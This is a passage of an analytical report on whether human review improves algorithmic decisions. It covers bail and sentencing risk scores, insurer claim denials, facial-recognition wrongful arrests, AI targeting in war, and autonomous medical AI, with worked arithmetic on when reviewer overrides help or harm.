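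The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved, and so how the algorithm's choices would have turned out.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less than arrests do on how heavily the police patrol an area.

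The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. They differed in how they used other information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict risk. They also became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. Judges can therefore improve on the score by using information it lacks, but most judges in this city introduced noise.

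### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The study analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge could release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the score and its recommendation.

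The researchers counted two errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a new offence, and demanding cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. They could not observe the second error directly, but randomisation let them measure how the score changed it. Let $S$ be the share of all cases in which the judge rightly gives a signature bond, and $N$ the share in which the judge needlessly demands cash. Together they make up everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this total the same, on average, with the score and without it, so

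$$N_{\text{with}} - N_{\text{without}} = S_{\text{without}} - S_{\text{with}}.$$

If the judge correctly grants ten more signature bonds with the score than without it, the judge must also make ten fewer unnecessary demands for cash. The court's records are enough to count those bonds.

Seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate and hardly changed the decisions. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 75 per cent when the judge had. Most of the apparent compliance was therefore agreement that would have occurred anyway. Studies that report only how often people agree with an AI cannot separate such agreement from the AI's influence.

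In Dane County, the judge often spared people needless cash bail by overriding the tool. Following the score in every case would have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions did. An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also suggested that the recommendations might be harsher than necessary. However, Ben-Michael and colleagues use interim data from only one county, and present the results as an illustration of their method.

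The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranked defendants correctly. The Wisconsin comparison also penalised the tool for recommending cash too often. In cases where the judge had not seen the score, the tool recommended cash about 36 per cent of the time and the judge demanded it about 25 per cent of the time. A tool that ranks people well could still do badly on the second test if its designers set the threshold for recommending cash too low. A county with such a tool might do better to change the threshold than to ask its judges for more overrides.

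### Sentencing, where the right answer is disputed

Green notes that when the Indiana Supreme Court approved risk scores in sentencing in 2010, it trusted trial judges to give them "appropriate weight". It is hard to test whether they do. Bail judges in Angelova's city may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentencing judge may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender is not necessarily a mistake.

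In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research by Stevenson and Doleac on a Virginia tool that identifies low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often departed from its advice. A rough simulation suggested that following it consistently would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from it depends on how much extra crime is acceptable to reduce imprisonment.

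Judges' departures from the advice also affected some groups more than others. Black offenders in Virginia tended to get longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. In Kentucky, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so a reform meant to release more people before trial widened the racial gap. But Virginia judges also softened the tool's effect on young offenders, whose sentences it would have lengthened because it treated youth as a sign of risk.

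Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time. But Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, finds that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice may expect less criticism if that person commits a crime.

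People without a judge's training may be easier to sway. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes experiments in which participants judged legal cases with AI support that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, their verdicts departed further from what the testimony indicated if they saw the AI's assessment before forming their own judgment.

### Insurers accused of automatic denials

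Researchers have run no comparable trials inside health insurers. Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, journalism and official inquiries.

In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The estates allege that the company used the estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary, and that it pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

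In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge ruled that the allegations, if true, could amount to a breach, but did not decide whether the tool was inaccurate or whether employees had deferred to it.

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict is wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure comes from the share of denials reversed when patients appealed, but according to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 9,980 denials were right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure has the same selection problem as the bail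 data, without the random assignment that helps to solve it.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. These figures do not establish that software caused the increase or that the refusals were wrong.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had already picked out claims where the treatment was not on an approved list for the diagnosis, and a doctor could sign off many denials at once.

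Cigna says the system is simple sorting software, not AI, and applies to bills for care patients have already received. Patients sued in California, where a judge let part of the case continue in 2025. If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' files, and their review was only nominal. Some of the denials could still have been correct under Cigna's rules.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, began its own experiment in six states, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

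Medicare pays these companies a share of the money it saves on care they turn down, adjusted for measures of quality. The clinician who is supposed to catch the AI's wrong recommendations to refuse care therefore works for a company that may earn more if the refusals stand. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, which offers some protection, but only if someone has the time to object. Medicare could measure more directly how often the companies' clinicians catch these mistakes by giving independent clinicians a random sample of requests, without the AI's output, and comparing their decisions with the companies'.

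### Why more scepticism would not always help

Some reviewers trust AI too much, like the recruiter who rejects candidates rated red at a glance, but the bail judge who overrides half of the recommendations to detain does not. Telling every reviewer to trust AI less would probably help a pupil with a harsh mark. In the city Angelova studied, it could lead judges to override more recommendations, with most of those overrides no better than chance. In the hiring experiment, it would let professionals favour their own nationality more.

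Workload may explain part of the difference. A recruiter or an insurer's doctor who disagrees with the software has to open a file they could otherwise skip. A judge has to decide each case anyway, so disagreeing takes little extra effort. Judges are also used to exercising discretion, and they aren't expected to clear 300,000 cases in two months. No study has compared these professions on the same task under the same time pressure, so this explanation is a guess. An employer could test part of it cheaply by having managers read a random sample of red applications in full and counting how many they would then invite to interview.

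## Do police and armed forces check an AI identification before acting on it?

Police and armies use AI to work out who someone is, for example whether a mug shot shows the thief in a shop's security footage, or whether a man in a war zone belongs to an armed group. An identification is easier to check than a prediction like a bail risk score, because other facts, such as where the person was that day, can confirm it or rule it out. In most of the known wrongful arrests that followed an AI identification in the United States, police acted without looking for those facts. Outsiders know much less about whether armies look for them.

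### How a face search produces suspects

A detective starts with a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. Facial recognition software converts the face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for every photograph in a database, and returns the most similar faces in order. The detective or a trained examiner then picks one candidate, or none. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. Nobody has independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

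Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. That would be very safe at a door where it compares each visitor with the photograph on their own identity card. But a search of a database of 10 million people makes 10 million comparisons, so the expected number of innocent matches is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10.$$

If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds them, only one of the eleven names on the list is right. If the culprit is not in the database, every name is wrong, and there may be no way to tell that from the list.

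A smaller database gives fewer false matches. At the same rate, the St. Louis area's system, which holds more than 250,000 mug shots, would return an innocent person in one of every four searches. But blurred or badly lit images raise the rate, which can also differ between groups. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software was up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as white men. At 100 times the rate, each St. Louis search would return 25 innocent people. The best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, but most still misidentify some groups more often.

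The innocent people on the list also look like the culprit, because the software selected them for their resemblance. A detective who compares the two photographs will therefore see a likeness, and so may a witness. A useful check must use information that the search did not. If work rotas and phone records would clear 95 per cent of innocent people (an invented figure), they would usually clear all or nearly all of the ten lookalikes, while a second look at the faces might clear hardly any.

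### Arrests that followed a match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, for stealing watches from a shop. A state examiner had picked his photograph from hundreds that facial recognition software returned, and later testified that she "loved" the thickness of his lips and his pattern of facial hair. Police then showed six photographs to a shop employee who had seen the security video but not the theft, and the employee chose Williams. The examiner and the employee had both compared his face with the same footage, so neither independently confirmed the match.

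The Washington Post obtained records from 40 police departments, but only 23 had kept enough detail to show whether officers had corroborated AI matches. Of those, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match", which sounds like automation bias. However, the investigation counted departments that had made any such arrests, so it doesn't show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence. Departments that kept less detailed records may also behave differently.

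A match can also distort the evidence that police collect afterwards. The same investigation found that a detective in St. Louis had searched with a blurry still of an attacker whose hood and surgical mask hid much of his face. The victim had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. When police showed him six photographs, he first pointed to another man, then wavered. An officer encouraged him to imagine two of the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Christopher Gatlin, one of the software's candidates. That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

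Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 publicly known wrongful arrests. It was written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that opposes police use of facial recognition. In at least seven cases, police put the software's candidate into a photo line-up and the witness picked that person. Simple checks could have stopped several of the arrests. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller than the suspect. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma when the frauds took place.

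A correct face match can still lead to a mistaken arrest. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a face search correctly identified him in a bank's video. Vernau had been in the bank that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the transaction's time stamp would have revealed the mistake.

More cases have reached the courts in 2026. Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested at gunpoint while she was babysitting, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). In Reno, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger testified that an arrest of this kind required corroboration and that he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.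 Clearing someone's name can take longer than freeing them. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an innocent man whose police report remained after a judge ordered it expunged.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because most police departments do not have to report their face recognition searches and many defendants never learn of them. Police credit face recognition with solving difficult cases, including many from the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But investigators in the Capitol cases also gathered phone location data and social media posts, so those convictions support using a match as a lead and then checking it.

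### What the judge who signs the warrant can see

When police apply for an arrest warrant, a judge reviews the evidence, which ought to be a second check on the match. But the judge depends on what the officer chooses to include.

Police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application did not mention that the probe image was poor, or that licence-plate records indicated his vehicles were outside the county around that time. It says the application also left out that Dillon lived in Fort Myers, too far away to be the "regular" customer police were looking for.

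Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police replied that two witnesses also picked out Dillon's photograph. That would be strong evidence if police had found Dillon some other way, but it is much weaker because software chose him for his resemblance to the man the witnesses saw.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed. Police in the town of Florence had arrested him for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found good reason to believe that the warrant would have been refused if the detective had explained how he identified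 Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide the case. Florence was one of the 15 departments in the newspaper's investigation almost two years earlier, when the local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

### Detroit's rules

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and in June 2024 agreed to new police rules. The settlement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, lets the court enforce them for four years. A search must now go through these steps:

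1. An investigator may request a search only for a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion, and only with a still image.
2. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on any lead.
3. The investigator must find independent, reliable evidence against the person before a photo line-up. A match and a line-up identification together are still not enough for an arrest.
4. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the line-up. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and none of them may come from the face search.
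5. Two commanding officers must approve an arrest or a warrant request in writing.
6. The warrant request must include a report on the search, listing anything about the probe image that makes the match less reliable.

The third step matters most. The second adds reviewers, but they compare the same two faces, as do the two people who must verify a match under the EU AI Act. Detroit's 2019 policy already required a supervisor's approval and banned arrests based solely on a match, yet police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A ban on relying "solely" on a match lets officers count a line-up as the extra evidence, and the new rules close that gap. The sixth step gives the judge some of the information that Dillon's lawyers say was missing from the warrant application in his case. Indiana has since passed a law similar to Detroit's third rule.

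Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the new rules, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no breaches of policy that year.

These figures show that the police now search much less, which protects people from false matches but doesn't show that officers check the remaining matches well. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It had completed the audit of past arrests that the settlement required, but did not immediately provide the findings. In 2020, about 60 per cent of 115 searches produced a possible match. With fewer such leads, more crimes may go unsolved, but nobody has published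 an estimate of how many.

### Human control over weapons

A soldier usually needs no warrant to act on an AI identification, and no court can reverse a mistaken killing. But the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Governments disagree about how much of that verification a human must do.

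Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, but it has no agreed definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, for example by holding fire if a target surrenders. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Someone who approves targets without knowing how the system chooses them would fail the second condition.

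Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It avoids the word "control". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, and the department must test them realistically.

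Supporters of the directive can point to a warship under missile attack, where the crew cannot approve every shot and must exercise their judgment when they switch the defences on. Critics reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum for human judgment. Sparrow's objection that nobody can bear responsibility for the deaths also concerns weapons that select their own targets. But an officer who approves a strike on a person named by a computer is selecting the target, at least formally, so the weapon is not autonomous under the directive's definition, even if the approval takes only a few seconds.

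### Lavender

The best-known allegation of this kind comes from an investigation of Israel's war in Gaza that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that an AI system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

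The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred identifications, found that about 10 per cent were wrong, and then allowed staff to treat the system's output largely as an order. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The sources said another system sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home, where the army could bomb him.

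If the figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours. Checking that the target was a man would catch a wrongly marked woman but miss every wrongly marked man, such as someone who shared a militant's name or had been given that militant's old phone.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that an attack would satisfy international law and the army's own rules.

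The 37,000 names, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews all come from anonymous testimony, which outsiders have not been able to check against military records. The 20 seconds may describe one officer's practice and not the army's. The investigation also does not establish how many of the people marked were attacked. The army's description of its rules is no better as evidence of what analysts did, because rules are not always followed. Fifteen American police departments had arrested people without the evidence that most of those departments' policies required. Both accounts say that a person approved each target, but they differ on whether that person looked at anything beyond the computer's output. The army could settle this by releasing records of which files analysts opened and for how long.

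### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, argued about autonomous weapons. ASIS International's *Legal Report* says that Anthropic's contract, renewed in 2025, ruled out using its technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

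Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI was too unreliable to power weapons with no human involvement. The department said it had no wish to use AI that way, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That is reasonable, since voters can replace a government but not a supplier. Still, "lawful" is a weak limit here, because no US law bans autonomous weapons in general and the department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. OpenAI, a rival company, announced an agreement with the department that month. It bars OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, and it cites the 2023 version of the directive.

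On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its products in their defence work. A California judge temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", Semafor reported. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic won again in California in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports, while the Washington case continued.

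The August ruling did not oblige the department to keep using Anthropic's products, and Outlook Business reported that the department planned to stop by 30 September. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official who later insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The courts have been deciding whether the government may treat a supplier this way, and not how much human judgment a strike requires. Anthropic's condition would not settle that second question either, because a system in which an officer approves each name after 20 seconds is not fully autonomous.

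### The talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. By the start of 2026 they still had no treaty. Negotiators had been working on a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the United States' preferred term, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control". They were due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

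The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against it, and the United States voted against the next year's resolution. The Assembly could start negotiations on a treaty without either country, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

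## What if the AI alone is more accurate than the person?

Laws that require human review usually assume that a person will improve the decision, or at least not make it worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that this will soon be false for much of medicine. They predict that AI working alone will probably give better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. If they are right, a hospital that insists on human review will harm some of the patients it is trying to protect.

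### Why a doctor might make a good AI worse

Emanuel and colleagues confine their argument to cognitive tasks: taking a patient's history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Surgery and childbirth are outside it. The argument runs:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at these tasks. It is also improving, while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
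2. Once AI is consistently better than people at a task, a person who corrects it will probably lower its accuracy, because people wrongly overrule it.
3. Therefore AI alone will probably do these tasks better than a doctor with AI. It should be ready for some medical work, perhaps a lot, by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes evidence that AI can outperform doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of 302 of those cases. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI typically reached the best dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it.

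*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 per cent. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts. Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone were beating the best teams of people and computers.

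Most of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that the case for AI therefore "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing on real patients, and says the lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment is holding it up. Chess is also a weak analogy because the computer sees the whole board and both players agree on what counts as winning.

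Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that improving measurable steps of care often fails to make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved how staff documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The system advised clinicians rather than replacing them, so the trial does not refute Emanuel, but it does show why a score on diagnostic reasoning cannot establish whether patients would be healthier.

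However, companies have since replaced GPT-4 and o3 with stronger models, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies tested older versions of ChatGPT. But they accept that in radiology, AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

Two of the four authors could profit if regulators allowed AI to treat patients without a doctor. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This financial interest is a reason to check their choice of studies, but it does not make their argument wrong.

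### The American Medical Association's reply

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors, so it has an interest too. Its *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published the same month, argues that individual tasks will change but doctors will remain responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. The AMA wants doctors to keep enough independent expertise to oversee AI and answer for the results. Its delegates also voted to seek laws that would let autonomous AI work only at the direction of the treating physician, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

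The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, answered Emanuel more directly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Whyte did not think that "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practising medicine. This is a good argument for keeping a doctor involved in the patient's care, but it does not show that the doctor should be able to change the AI's diagnosis. A hospital could let AI make the diagnosis and have a doctor examine the patient, explain the result and discuss what to do.

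Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. epocrates reports that AI diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians in a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026. The AI was correct in 67.1 per cent of cases and the physicians in 50 to 55.3 per cent. The gap was widest when there was least information, as in early triage. But the study covered only reasoning from text, and a patient with chest pain also needs someone to examine them and act quickly.

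### When review makes decisions more accurate

Emanuel's second premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision, so that changing a wrong output always makes it right and changing a right one always makes it wrong. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate and $f$ the false override rate. The AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the reviewer spoils $af$ of them. It is wrong in the remaining $1-a$, and the reviewer rescues $(1-a)c$. Accuracy after review is therefore

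$$a - af + (1-a)c,$$

so review helps only if the rescued cases outnumber the spoiled ones, that is, if $(1-a)c > af$.

Suppose the AI is right in 95 of every 100 cases and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, or 2.5 cases. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs, that adds 1.9 errors, and accuracy rises to 95.6 per cent. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 4 per cent, that adds 3.8 errors, and accuracy falls to 93.7 per cent.

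The break-even rate drops quickly as the AI improves. For a reviewer who always catches half of the mistakes:

| AI's accuracy | False override rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 2.6% |
| 99% | about 0.5% |
| 99.9% | about 0.05% |

The last row uses a figure Emanuel gave Southwick when explaining why doctors' corrections would tend to introduce errors. With an AI that good, a reviewer could wrongly overrule no more than one correct output in 2,000 before review added more errors than it removed. Review is harder still when there are many possible diagnoses, because a doctor who rejects a wrong one may replace it with another wrong one.

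The arithmetic does not show how often reviewers will overrule a good AI. In the study of 32,501 lung scans, radiologists overturned only about one correct output in 400, and they corrected many more errors than they added. Reviewers may also object less often as they learn that a tool is reliable. They would then probably catch a smaller share of its errors too, so their review might do little harm or good.

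An accuracy figure also gives every error the same weight. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans for cancer with 95 per cent accuracy, and two reviewers each correct 25 of its 50 errors. The first flags 25 cancers the AI missed, and the second dismisses 25 false alarms that would have led to needless biopsies. If a missed cancer does twice as much harm as a needless biopsy, the first reviewer's corrections prevent twice as much harm as the second's.

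| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in errors | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds flags (false override rate 4%) | 25 missed cancers | 38 needless biopsies | 13 more | 12 units less |
| Dismisses flags (false override rate 2%) | 25 needless biopsies | 19 missed cancers | 6 fewer | 13 units more |

The first reviewer does patients some good despite lowering accuracy, while the second raises accuracy but harms them. A hospital must therefore decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other before it can decide whether to keep its reviewers.

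### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Emanuel and colleagues rely heavily on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, when the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person made the results worse than the AI's own. When people did better, adding AI improved their results.

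It is not surprising that people working with a more accurate AI did worse than the AI alone, since anyone who defers to it in a fixed share of disagreements ends up with an accuracy between their own and the AI's. Where people were more accurate than the AI, they gained from using it, so they must have deferred more often when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests some ability to tell the difference. The experiments predate today's models, so they are better evidence of how people combine two opinions than of how accurate AI is now.

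*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how 227 radiologists combined their own judgment with an AI's predictions when reading chest X-rays. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had only the image. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

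The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when the probability was in the middle range. Access to the patient's clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 per cent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

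Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although both were based largely on the same image. If a shadow on the X-ray looks like fluid to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The researchers then worked out when the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction should decide a case. A system would use the AI's prediction for each X-ray to choose among them, weighing the expected harm from errors against about $10 for the radiologist's time. If missing a condition cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss was extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's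 prediction. The two-to-one weighting of misses and false alarms in the cancer example comes from this study. The researchers inferred it from the radiologists' recommendations.

This conclusion depends on the radiologists' mistakes in combining the information. If they had combined it perfectly, the best system would have sent far more cases to a radiologist with AI. Even with those mistakes, 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI's help. The AI dates from 2019 and did not use the clinical history, so a newer system that did might take over more of the cases that the study assigned to people.

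A related experiment suggests that people may add little to the accuracy of better AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had online participants judge whether statements were true or false. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the other statements to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. The researchers then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the AI in the experiment. People would still judge a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but the combined accuracy would barely exceed that of the AI alone. The participants were not experts and had no information that the AI could not have had, so people who can examine a patient may remain useful for longer.

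Splitting cases this way helps accountability because a radiologist who reads an uncertain scan without the AI's prediction has to form an independent view and can't simply approve the AI's answer. The hospital would have to answer for the other scans, which the AI would read alone, and could not blame a reviewer for mistakes.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is moving towards AI decisions without review in one narrow area. Under a January 2026 agreement, an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists high blood pressure, diabetes and depression among the conditions these drugs treat. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and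 the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The plan withdraws human review in stages. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the company checks a 10 per cent sample of the AI's decisions, and in the third it checks cases at random. If 10 of 1,000 renewals were mistakes, a 10 per cent sample would catch about one of them. That might be enough to estimate the error rate, but it would not protect the patients affected by the other nine.

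Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor considered 97 per cent of the recommended renewals appropriate.

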